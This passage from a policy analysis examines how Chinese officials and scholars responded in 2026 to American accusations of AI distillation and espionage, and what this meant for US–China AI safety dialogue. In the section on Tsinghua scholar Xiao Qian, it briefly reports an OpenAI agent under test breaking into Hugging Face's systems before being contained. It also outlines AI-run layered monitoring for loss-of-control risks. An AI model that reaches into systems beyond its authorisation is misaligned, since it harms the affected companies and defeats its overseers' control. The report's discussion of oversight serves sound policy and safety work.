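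This is a stronger defence than July's claim about release dates, since it would hold even if Chinese companies were proven to have distilled on a large scale. But it is hard to reconcile with the word "groundless", which the ministry used again. If distillation is normal and everyone does it, the American charge might be unfair or hypocritical without being false.

### The spy allegation

In the autumn, American officials went from alleging distillation to alleging espionage, claiming that a person in contact with Nvidia's then chief executive had links to Chinese intelligence. *Would Jensen Huang’s fall dent China’s AI ambitions?* (Ng, 2026) points out that they gave no public evidence. China denies the allegation. Guo issued the first denial on 30 October, when he dismissed the press report of the allegation as "groundless speculation" (AFP, *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO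 Jensen Huang*, 2026). On 9 November he called the allegation "nothing but smears against China" (ABC News, *China dismisses a spy plot claim involving Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026).

Three days later Mao went beyond denial and attributed a motive to the United States, saying it "should stop fabricating the 'Chinese spy' narratives as a pretext for imposing technology restrictions" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026*). The Chinese wording is harsher. The headline in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, *外交部：美方应当停止编造所谓的间谍叙事、为实施科技封锁寻找借口* (2026), uses 科技封锁, "technology blockade", where the official English has "restrictions".

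The official English translation also softened Guo's April answer. AFP's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026) quotes him as calling the American claims "a slanderous smear" and demanding an end to "containment and suppression". Of these phrases, the official English version kept only the reference to containment. An apparent change of tone between two Chinese replies may therefore reflect only a difference in translation.

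### What stayed the same and what changed

In every reply, Chinese officials deny the charge and accuse Washington of an ulterior motive. In April they said Washington wanted containment, in July an excuse to sanction Chinese companies, in September a monopoly, and in November a pretext to restrict technology. They also cited self-reliance in the July statement, in Mao's September reply and, as "independent innovation", in her November one. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* says that Beijing had already used this theme against the White House's original accusation, but Guo's answer of 24 April doesn't contain it.

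The most important change came after the presidents met in May. In April, Guo could appeal only to a general interest in scientific exchange. Since the meeting, both ministries have referred to what the presidents agreed, and the commerce ministry's September statement specifically mentions the dialogue between governments on AI. This lets Beijing present an American accusation as a failure to honour the summit agreement, which implies that Washington should keep its side of it. It also makes it easier for Beijing to blame Washington if the talks fail.

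China's commerce ministry began making threats in July, and it is the only ministry to have done so. This division makes sense because the commerce ministry oversees export rules, which it can use to retaliate, while the foreign ministry arranges summits. When both ministries responded to the same advisory on 9 September, only the commerce ministry mentioned countermeasures.

### Whether Beijing made talks conditional

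A demand that Washington stop making accusations differs from a condition, which would say what China will withhold until it does. The replies contain several demands:

| Reply | What it told Washington to stop | What it threatened | What it said about cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, 24 April | Containing Chinese science and technology | Nothing | Washington should choose scientific exchange and cooperation |
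| Commerce ministry, 27 July | Defaming Chinese companies and threatening them with sanctions | "All measures necessary" against action that substantially harms Chinese interests | The two sides should strengthen dialogue on AI and improve its governance |
| Mao, 9 September | Making false allegations | Nothing | The two countries should step up cooperation |
| Commerce ministry, 9 September | No direct demand, but an objection to "politicizing" distillation | "Resolute countermeasures" if Washington uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies | China is willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" |
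| Mao, 12 November | Fabricating "Chinese spy" narratives | Nothing | China is ready to carry out what the presidents agreed |

In these replies, Chinese officials neither make AI safety talks conditional on an end to the accusations nor threaten to leave the talks. The commerce ministry came closest in September, when it offered dialogue in one paragraph of its statement and threatened countermeasures in the next. The ministry also said that discussions must rest on "equality, mutual benefit and win-win cooperation". This is standard diplomatic language, but a Chinese negotiator could later use it to argue that a government that punishes Chinese companies isn't treating China as an equal. The ministry didn't specify the countermeasures, so they could include cancelling a dialogue. But when China suspended talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, it explicitly linked the suspension to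 the visit, and it hasn't made a similar link between AI safety talks and the accusations.

The commerce ministry has made two conditional threats to retaliate, in July if US action substantially harmed Chinese interests and in September if the US acted to suppress Chinese AI companies. Accusations alone drew only protests. This fits the view that sanctions endanger talks through retaliation much more than accusations do, although Beijing has said only what it might do and could act differently.

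On 12 November, a BBC reporter asked Mao whether the spy allegation would affect the presidents' expected meeting, and how China would react if it led to tighter limits on technology exports. Mao said the two governments were in close communication about meetings between their leaders, and she made no threats in reply to the question about exports. The state-owned *Global Times* had already blamed unnamed spoilers rather than the White House. In a passage quoted by ABC News, it said that whenever relations improve "there are often those firing shots from the shadows". This explanation makes it easier for China to keep negotiating with the US president.

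The replies give more mixed support to the idea that accusations lead Beijing to see safety proposals as containment. Chinese officials openly say that the accusations serve containment. But Guo said so on the first day, and Chinese diplomats had complained about chip controls at the Geneva talks two years earlier, so the accusations seem to have added to an existing grievance. None of the replies extends the complaint to American proposals on AI safety, and the commerce ministry's July statement lists better AI governance as a goal of dialogue.

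All five replies came shortly before a planned meeting between the presidents. Guo's came about three weeks before the May summit, the commerce ministry's July statement two months before the September meeting, both September replies about two weeks before that meeting, and Mao's last reply in the week before the November summit in Shenzhen. Each time, Beijing had an unusually good reason to keep its threats vague. It is unknown how Beijing would respond with no summit to protect, and the calm tone of the 2026 replies may reflect this timing as much as any settled view that talks should continue despite accusations.

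### Countermeasures and China's own secrets

The most concrete measure Beijing has reportedly considered is restricting foreigners' access to Chinese models. Reuters' *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models*, published on 7 July, describes meetings over the previous month between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The commerce ministry led the meetings, and officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, also attended. Two of Reuters' three anonymous sources said officials discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and more open ones. Two sources said the limits might cover only future models, and it was unclear whether or when they would take effect.

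This could still serve as retaliation for the theft accusations, but the meetings took place before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so they can't have been a response to the accusation that followed. They could have been a response to the April memorandum, but the sources gave other reasons. Two said Chinese authorities feared that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in software and exploit them against China. In June the US government had also barred foreign nationals from access to Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide for a time because it couldn't check its users' nationality.

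One source told Reuters that the officials had also discussed making the theft or leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under China's national security law. The idea resembles the American argument that advanced AI is a national asset and the state must stop foreigners from taking it. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reports that China also tightened its rules in June on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, data and technology. Authorities investigated Manus and several other AI startups for possible breaches of export controls, as part of closer scrutiny of companies moving abroad.

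In September, the commerce ministry's spokesperson described China's open-source models as open to companies everywhere, including American ones. That is hard to reconcile with reports that, two months earlier, the ministry had discussed closing some of them off. The plan may have lapsed, or it may apply only to models that don't exist yet. The ministry may also want to keep the option open.

These measures could affect safety cooperation whatever Washington says about theft. The reported advice to Chinese AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States dates from 2025 or earlier, before the American campaign against distillation began in February 2026. A Chinese scientist may stay away from a meeting in California because Beijing fears losing secrets, rather than out of offence at an American accusation. A law against leaks could make researchers nervous about discussing test results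 even at meetings in China. Outside experts can examine an open-weight model without its maker's help, so limits on foreign access would make it harder for them to check Chinese models for dangerous abilities.

### How much a public denial reveals

Mao rejected the September advisory, evidently without studying it. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), she told reporters that she hadn't read the specific reports. The ministry's English transcript omits this remark. Her answer was the government's standing position on such charges, and it is almost no evidence of whether these particular ones were true.

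The Next Web notes that the ministry left much unanswered, as did the companies, as far as is publicly known. Mao did not dispute any of the advisory's claims about particular companies, or about how they routed requests and shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. Governments seldom argue over an intelligence document line by line, especially just before a summit, so silence on these details isn't an admission. But the ministry would probably have issued the same denial even if every detail had been correct.

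For the same reason, the replies are poor evidence of how offended Chinese officials are. A spokesperson would call the accusation a smear whether the leadership was furious or barely interested. The replies are better evidence of what the government is willing to commit to publicly. A public threat to abandon the AI dialogue would be embarrassing to withdraw, so its absence over seven months is some evidence that the government was unwilling to commit to leaving, even allowing for the summits.

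Officials can say quite different things in private. In July, US Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned them that some collection of American models' output could amount to theft of intellectual property. A US official quoted in a Reuters report of 17 November, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs*, said the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but were open to acting where the conduct really was theft. They made no concrete commitments. The account comes from one American official, and China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, didn't comment. The offer might also mean little, because even American lawyers disagree about when distillation counts as theft.

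Still, Chinese officials have not conceded in any of their public replies that there might be anything to act on. If the account is accurate, they could discuss the accusation as a practical problem in the same month that their commerce ministry publicly called it hegemonic behaviour. They had some reason not to deny it flatly in private. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese companies and universities had used output from American models to build training data. It also found that Beijing was encouraging distillation in general to bring cheap AI into factories.

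## How Chinese scholars and analysts read the accusations

Most Chinese scholars and commentators who have written about the accusations agree with their government that American companies want protection from cheap competitors and that Washington wants to slow China down. They say much less about whether Chinese companies did what the Americans allege. Specialists in US–China dialogue tend to conclude that the worsening mood makes official talks more necessary.

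### The double-standard argument

One of the fullest Chinese replies is *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation*, an analysis dated 20 May 2026 from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in Shanghai. The Fudan analysts first note that Anthropic called distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method" in its February announcement against three Chinese companies. They then cite two American precedents, Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, language models trained on text from OpenAI's GPT models. They ask why the same practice becomes theft when Chinese companies adopt it.

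They also say that American companies distill Chinese models. In March 2026 the American company behind the coding tool Cursor launched Composer 2, a model it promoted as "frontier-level at coding". Developers noticed the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl" in data the service returned, and a co-founder admitted that the company had built the model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. A colleague later said that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make the finished model.

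The clearest example is Anthropic, which a group of authors sued for allegedly downloading about 7 million pirated books to train its models. In September 2025, the company agreed to a proposed settlement of $1.5 billion. When it accused the Chinese companies five months later, Elon Musk mocked it, saying they had stolen what Anthropic itself had stolen from human programmers.

These examples show that American developers have been relaxed about taking from others, but they differ from the conduct Washington condemns. The Stanford and Berkeley teams said openly where their training text came from. Cursor further trained Kimi K2.5's weights, which Moonshot had published for anyone to download, rather than distilling the model. Moonshot could fairly complain that Cursor hid the model's origin, but Cursor didn't need a false identity to get the model.

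The book case is a closer comparison because it depended on how a company got its material. In June 2025 a California court held that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but let the claims about pirated copies go ahead. If a court reasoned about distillation in the same way, it would distinguish between learning from a model's answers and opening thousands of fake accounts to collect them. Kratsios makes roughly the same distinction. The settlement makes Anthropic look hypocritical but doesn't help the companies Anthropic accused.

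The analysts' case is weakest on deception, which is the strongest American complaint. They report Anthropic's charge that the three companies used a massive number of fake accounts, but they don't dispute the number, offer another explanation or argue that the access restrictions were unfair. They also acknowledge that Kratsios's memorandum accepts legitimate distillation, yet later write as though he had condemned all training on American outputs.

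The analysts are more persuasive on how much distillation explains. A distiller sees a model's answers but not its internal design, so DeepSeek can't have copied from American models the attention mechanisms that make its own models cheap to run on long texts. This fits Toner's caution. The analysts go too far when they suggest that distillation matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because distillers also use stronger models to grade answers in reinforcement learning. The popularity figures they cite don't prove much either. Developers have made over 113,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with 27,000 of Meta's Llama, but people choose a model because it is good and cheap, wherever its skills came from.

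Near the end, the analysts say they expect the American measures to cause a sudden short-term rise in "alignment costs" and "a gap in the supply of high-quality synthetic data". Alignment here means the late stage of training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably, and synthetic data is text generated by another model. This prediction is a concession, because cutting off American outputs would cause such a gap only if developers had been depending on them.

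The analysts think American companies want the government to protect their investment in training from cheap competitors, and they note that Anthropic also used its February announcement to argue for controls on chip exports. This account of the companies' motives is plausible and is a reason to check their claims, but the claims could still be true.

The Fudan analysts say very little about safety. They don't answer the American warning that distilled models may lack safeguards, and they mention red lines only to warn against "unilaterally defined" ones. They also don't mention the AI dialogue that the two presidents had agreed to a few days earlier, although the Chinese original may predate the summit. The same centre takes frontier risks seriously elsewhere. Fudan University has published a summary of Anthropic's proposal that leading laboratories coordinate a slowdown or pause, and an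 article laying out Amodei's case for regulation. In its account of the May summit, it describes the long-term prospects for AI cooperation as "promising".

The analysts connect the two subjects once, when discussing the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023 to advance safety research. They cite a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the forum in April 2026 to share information about Chinese distillation, and note that this was not part of its stated agenda. Chinese scientists who had regarded the forum as a safety organisation now have reason to wonder whether it also works against Chinese companies.

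### Pan-securitization

The Fudan analysts call the American treatment of distillation "pan-securitization" (泛安全化), a critical Chinese term for treating ordinary economic or technical matters as national security threats. In international relations, securitization means that a leader presents an issue as a threat to survival and so wins support for measures that people would otherwise resist. The prefix "pan-" (泛) adds the complaint that a government does this to almost everything. The analysts say that American companies turned a technical dispute into a charge of theft, and that officials turned the theft into a security threat that justified export bills and a diplomatic campaign.

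President Xi Jinping has made the same complaint in official language. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). In the same part of the speech, he said that AI must be secure, controllable and always under human control. So a Chinese official or scholar who complains of pan-securitization isn't necessarily dismissing the dangers of AI. This is harder to follow because Chinese has one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both "safety" and "security".

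Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, has come closest to defining the limits of legitimate security concerns. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, summarises an article Cai published on 14 May. Cai wants the two countries to cooperate on high-risk problems, including cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control over autonomous systems, and AI in nuclear command, but warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of talent.

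However, these lists overlap. An open-weight model that can break into computer systems is both an open-source model and a source of cyberattacks, and so is a distilled copy that anyone can download. Cai's other conditions may help more in a negotiation. Cai asks for reciprocity, with both sides exchanging incident reports and testing methods, and says China wouldn't accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. An American proposal to test only Chinese models for signs of distillation would fail that condition, while a joint test of both countries' models for hacking ability might pass it.

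Chinese critics usually accuse only Washington of pan-securitization, although Beijing also treats AI companies as security assets. Chinese officials have reportedly discussed making leaks of AI technology a national security offence. The critics would be more persuasive abroad if they also objected to such measures at home.

### The scholars who work on dialogue

Xiao Qian comes closer to doing so. She is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, which has held an unofficial AI dialogue with the Brookings Institution since 2019. Her first article on the theft claims appeared on 22 April, a day before Kratsios's memorandum, and responded to a report by the House Select Committee on China titled "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must". In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026), Xiao neither accepts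 nor rejects the allegations. "Whether fully substantiated or not," she writes, such beliefs increasingly shape American policy.

Xiao worries about the change in how Americans talk about safety. She thinks Washington's focus has moved from ethical risks and algorithmic harms towards competition and control, so that its language of safety is "increasingly fused with national security considerations". This is close to the fear that American safety proposals are a cover for containment, but she describes a gradual shift over several years and doesn't say that the theft accusations caused it. She also sees large American AI companies becoming gatekeepers to advanced models, which leaves developing countries with few choices. She concludes that "excessive securitisation" complicates cooperation but also makes dialogue more urgent, particularly on military AI and infrastructure security.

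By September Xiao was more worried. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), which the Tsinghua centre posted on 3 September, places the quarrel over Kimi K3 and Bessent's threat of sanctions among a series of hostile moves by both countries. She lists US restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters. She also notes that a Chinese national database of software flaws reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. She warns that such exchanges could "undermine the very dialogue" the two governments had agreed to restart, and that strategic competition could overshadow it.

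Xiao blames Beijing for part of the problem. She writes that Chinese officials ask for technical talks without politics but haven't publicly set out an agenda, so Americans shape most of the proposed topics. She advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, stop describing every AI development as strategic rivalry, and leave room for technical exchanges. Xiao, an experienced participant in these dialogues, doesn't ask Washington to withdraw the distillation charge, and evidently thinks the timing of sanctions matters more than whether Americans keep complaining about it.

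She uses the Hugging Face incident as a practical argument for talks. In July, an OpenAI agent that was being tested got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and she reports that an open-source model from Z.ai helped contain it. Five days after her article appeared, the three American security agencies named Z.ai among the companies that had distilled American models, so Americans may need help in an emergency from a company that their government accuses of theft.

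Other Chinese specialists leave the accusations out. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same centre, published his proposals in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) just as the May summit began. He mentions neither theft nor distillation, although Anthropic had made its announcement three months earlier. He names older obstacles: both countries keep their nuclear systems secret, neither can easily verify what the other does, and they lack strategic trust. He wants the two countries to think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" and to agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command, since he considers a complete ban unrealistic.

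In June, the Tsinghua centre reprinted Sun's article with four others in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). One contributor, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, doesn't mention theft either. He believes the United States concentrates on ever more capable models, while China builds computing networks and data systems to spread AI through its economy. If he is right, the American view of China as a copier trying to win the same race leaves out much of what Chinese policy aims to do. But spreading AI through the economy also gives China a reason to distill American models, so his account isn't evidence against the accusation.

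Another contributor, Qi Haotian, is gloomier about the relationship and warns that the two countries may "win the race but lose security" in military AI. He considers their predicament worse than a security dilemma, because each wants to use the technology to shift the balance in its favour as well as to protect itself. On that view, a reassuring American tone would remove only some of the danger. Qi still favours talks and crisis management, since neither country wants an accidental war.

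In the week of the summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, made a case for working with the United States on AI governance. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, it argued that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue, and cited as an example the Mythos model from Anthropic, one of the main American accusers. It also held that only China and the United States could lead the world towards an effective system of governance.

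None of these scholars and analysts concludes that talks are pointless. The accusations didn't create their support for dialogue and haven't visibly weakened it. At the World Economic Forum in January, before the American campaign began, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a return to government talks on AI. But these writings may overstate how widely Chinese experts support talks. Many of the writers organise or attend dialogues for a living, and several wrote in the same week that their president met Trump. Scholars who think the talks are a waste of time have less reason to write about them, and that week would have been an awkward time to do so.

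### Who is asking China to slow down

People may be less receptive to a proposal from someone who has just accused them of theft. This can almost be tested with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because Chinese commentators reacted to his warnings about AI both before and after his company accused Chinese laboratories.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of advanced AI that describes the Chinese Communist Party as a serious threat. A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI later studied 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about that essay and three other American works, including Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) says that 85% of the articles and posts reported the arguments, often with urgency, without taking a position on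 them. AI Era, a technology account with millions of followers on the Chinese app WeChat, called Amodei "gentle and elegant".

The reaction to Anthropic's distillation announcement on 23 February was much more hostile. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* found that Chinese outlets repeatedly used the phrase "the thief crying thief" (贼喊捉贼). On the day of the announcement, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pressing Anthropic to remove limits on military use of Claude, and the technology site 36Kr read the announcement as lobbying that invoked the Chinese threat to help the company in that dispute. Anthropic had also said it could trace requests to individual researchers at Chinese laboratories. A columnist on the news site Guancha took this as proof that customers of closed models have no privacy, and as a strong selling point for open ones.

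Xinzhi Observatory, another Guancha column, was less hostile. It argued that Amodei fears powerful AI in anyone's hands, and pointed out that Anthropic also refused to give the American military unrestricted use of its models. The columnist thought Anthropic had adopted the American narrative of competition with China but was mainly concerned about dangerous capabilities spreading. President Trump barred the company from federal contracts because of the refusal. A company that merely wanted favours from Washington would have been unlikely to accept that loss, so the columnist had a good reason to take the safety concern as sincere.

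Amodei made his most direct appeal on 12 September, in an essay calling on AI companies to slow down so that people could keep control of increasingly capable systems. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. In the same essay, published four days after the American agencies' advisory, he asked Washington to tighten chip controls and crack down on Chinese distillation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had published a paper urging Americans not to "make it easier for the CCP to catch up".

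The *Global Times* cited several experts who attacked the proposal. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who said American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, said the companies were using the danger of runaway AI as a face-saving excuse because huge investments hadn't yet given them an overwhelming lead. According to Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'*, Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen, thought the China threat story also raises AI companies' value by making them look like strategic infrastructure.

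The strongest criticism came from Xiang Ligang, a veteran commentator on telecoms policy, in the same report. Xiang said that Amodei admits slowing AI worldwide would eventually require China's cooperation, yet also wants to restrict China's chips and models and widen the American lead. A Chinese negotiator would certainly ask why China should help arrange a pause that leaves it further behind. Amodei could answer that American companies can slow down only if their lead is secure, but that would give China no reason to help.

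A *Global Times* commentary likened his proposal to Cold War tactics and warned that shutting China out of AI innovation would make a loss of control more likely, according to TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*.

Coverage of Amodei went from admiring in January to hostile in September. His company accused Chinese laboratories of theft in between, but there are reasons to doubt that the accusation caused the change. The admiring coverage came mostly from technology accounts, while the hostile coverage came from a party newspaper that picks its own experts. The September essay also called for specific action against China while officials were preparing for a summit. The experts complained mainly about chip controls, commercial motives and the American wish to stay ahead. None of those quoted here based his argument on the distillation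 charge, and Xiang's objection does not depend on it.

Chinese opponents of a slowdown also have reasons unrelated to who is calling for one. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, did object to who was calling for a slowdown, saying that evidence and the market should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Xue Lan of Tsinghua was less confident, cautioning that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

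Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, published on 3 December, also reports that the panellists rejected the American companies' proposal but still saw room for safety cooperation with the American government through the official dialogue and the incident channel. By then the agencies had published their advisory and American officials had made the spy allegation. Gong wanted the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report.

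### What Chinese authors can publish

Nobody seems to have surveyed Chinese experts or the Chinese public about the theft accusations. The study of 61 articles measures what editors and users published, not what people think, and it covers four safety essays rather than the accusations. Its most useful finding here may be that only 43% of the Chinese sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, which is central to all four essays. For Amodei's January essay, the figure was 18%. One translator replaced "CCP" with "large state entities", and the financial outlet Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation but left out the paragraph that singles out the party as a threat.

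The study attributes these cuts mostly to self-censorship by individual writers and editors, and partly to readers who care more about technology than geopolitics. Many Chinese readers therefore read a version of Amodei that was friendlier to China than the original. The cuts protect his safety arguments from the hostility that accompanies them, but they also make the admiration expressed in January poor evidence of how Chinese readers would have received the whole essay.

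The authorities allow some criticism of AI. Lawfare notes that writers can raise concerns about lost jobs and scams in public, especially when they present them as a matter of responsible governance. A scholar who wrote that Chinese companies had defrauded American ones, or that Xi was wrong to agree to an AI dialogue, would be taking a much larger risk. So the Fudan analysts may pass over the fake accounts because they have no answer or because they can't print the one they have. Specialists may also all favour talks partly because the leadership chose talks first.

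Language and audience also affect what Chinese writers say. Xiao wrote her April article for the *South China Morning Post*, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, and its restraint suits foreign readers. The *Global Times* experts spoke to a newspaper that wanted indignation. Technical authors, who don't usually write about politics, are franker in their papers on distilling American models. People in China can evidently discuss distillation as engineering, but it becomes much harder to discuss once Americans call it theft.

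## What happened in unofficial dialogues and joint statements

The unofficial meetings that Xiao and Sun want to protect continued through the months of accusations. Americans who attended describe useful conversations, and in April 2026 leading scientists from several countries, including China and the United States, signed a new joint statement on AI risks. It is less clear whether the same people came as before and could discuss as much.

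### What participants report

KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, an NPR report from mid-September 2026, quotes four Americans involved in Track II talks. By then the three US security agencies had published their advisory, and the two presidents were due to meet in Washington the following week.

Samm Sacks joined several discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in summer 2026, when American officials accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable and threatened sanctions. She called the discussions "very substantive" and said she hears in the meetings a sense of "shared vulnerability and shared precarity created by AI". A year earlier, she had passed on a Chinese participant's complaint that the American AI Action Plan made it hard to argue for safeguards in China. She is evidently willing to report when American policy makes these conversations harder, so her favourable account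 of summer 2026 deserves some weight. But she doesn't think the quarrel is harmless. She called this a precarious moment and thought the usefulness of Track II (unofficial) dialogues was uncertain.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who takes part in dialogues on military AI, has seen Chinese interest in them grow. He said his Chinese counterparts regard their country as the underdog but now tell him that "AI is too important not to have these dialogues". He attributes the change to advances in the technology, which have made the risks clearer. This makes the effect of the accusations hard to isolate, because alarm about new models may draw people into talks while the accusations drive them away.

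Sarah Beran was the most pessimistic of the four. She was formerly the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council and is the incoming president of the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit that runs several Track II dialogues. She said AI was one of the hardest subjects to discuss because both sides fear supply chokepoints, being held back, and "AI being used as a cudgel". American chip controls and Chinese limits on rare earth exports are enough to explain all these fears, and she does not mention theft in her quoted remarks.

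Scott Kennedy, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, takes part in a dialogue on economics that includes AI. He said the talks help each side anticipate how the other might react, but that they need some support from both governments, and he currently sees a "vacuum" of leadership that Track II can't fill. Other participants told NPR that the Trump administration engages less with the dialogues than earlier administrations did. If they are right, experts could agree on something useful that nobody in Washington takes up. None of those quoted blames the theft accusations for the lack of leadership or the reduced engagement.

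Unofficial talks are most valuable when officials use the results. After China cut off military talks in 2022, Beran and her colleagues used Track II meetings to try out ideas for restarting them, including the officers' rank and the topics. They then took the ideas back to the official negotiations, and the two presidents agreed in 2023 to resume the talks. Shanahan credits years of quiet Track II work for the leaders' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) similarly says that the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University helped prepare the Geneva talks of May 2024.

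People who believe in dialogue have a stake in making claims like these. Beran's is the most convincing because she was in government at the time and can describe how she used the ideas. If Shanahan is also right that agreements take years to prepare, any harm to Track II in 2026 might not show in official talks for a long time.

### In China when the memorandum came out

*Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a trip that happened to overlap with the White House accusation. The three Americans landed in Shanghai on 22 April, the day before Kratsios issued his memorandum, and left Beijing six days later. They had come to discuss loss of control, the danger that AI systems become too capable and too independent for people to oversee and correct. While they were there, China's foreign ministry called the American allegations groundless.

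The visitors spoke at the Shanghai Forum at Fudan University and at the China and Globalization Forum in Beijing. Mark Beall, the first director of AI strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre, drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Karson Elmgren, a former OpenAI employee, explained how several layers of monitoring, some run by other AI systems, could supervise a system too complex for people to check alone. Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent, presented a method from intelligence work in which analysts look for early warning signs that a system is slipping out of control. The three also met privately with researchers, officials and company representatives, and consider these meetings among the most substantive conversations of the trip.

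So at least some Chinese officials were willing to discuss AI safety with a retired FBI agent and a former Pentagon official in the week of the accusation. But six days is too short to show how the accusation affected such talks. The organisers must have planned the two forums well in advance, and Beijing was preparing to receive President Trump. Kelly and his co-authors also published their account in the week of the summit to argue for engagement. They list encouraging political news from those weeks, including a planned visit to the same two cities by a bipartisan congressional delegation led by Senator Steve Daines, but they leave out Kratsios's memorandum. Perhaps nobody raised it with them, or they thought it would weaken their case.

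Other exchanges took place before and after the memorandum. In March, within weeks of Anthropic's announcement about distillation, Fynn Heide led a delegation to a joint safety seminar at Tsinghua, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Heide runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In May, Singapore hosted an international scientific exchange on AI safety research. Contributors to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) included people from Fudan, Zhejiang University and Huawei, the telecoms company that the United States put on the Entity List in 2019.

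These meetings are evidence that fear of leaks has not driven technical people out of the talks. They are weaker evidence of what those people are willing to tell each other, because a researcher can help write a list of research priorities in Singapore without revealing how to get past a particular model's safeguards.

### Visas, travel and politicians

None of NPR's four interviewees says the theft accusations led anyone to cancel a meeting or a Chinese colleague to withdraw. The evidence of other pressures is stronger, and most of those pressures began before the accusations.

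American visas were already a problem in October 2025, four months before the public campaign against distillation. That month, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing. In the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), delegates from both countries asked Washington to make it easier for Chinese scholars of AI and semiconductors to attend conferences and to "avoid unjustified visa denials". The American delegates evidently accepted that some denials had no good reason. Visa problems that predate the campaign, or Beijing's own travel advice, could therefore explain why a Chinese AI researcher missed an American conference in 2026.

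Holding dialogues outside the United States removes one obstacle, because Chinese scientists don't need American visas to attend. The five IDAIS meetings took place at Ditchley Park near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

Pressure from American politicians is uneven. Conservatives attacked Bernie Sanders for appearing with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026, yet that same spring Steve Daines, a Republican senator, was preparing to lead a delegation to China. Daines was doing preparatory work for his own party's president, while Sanders wanted international cooperation on regulating AI. These aims probably affected the reaction more than the nationality of the people they met. A young researcher has neither man's protection and may decide that a trip to Beijing isn't worth the trouble, a decision that would leave no public record.

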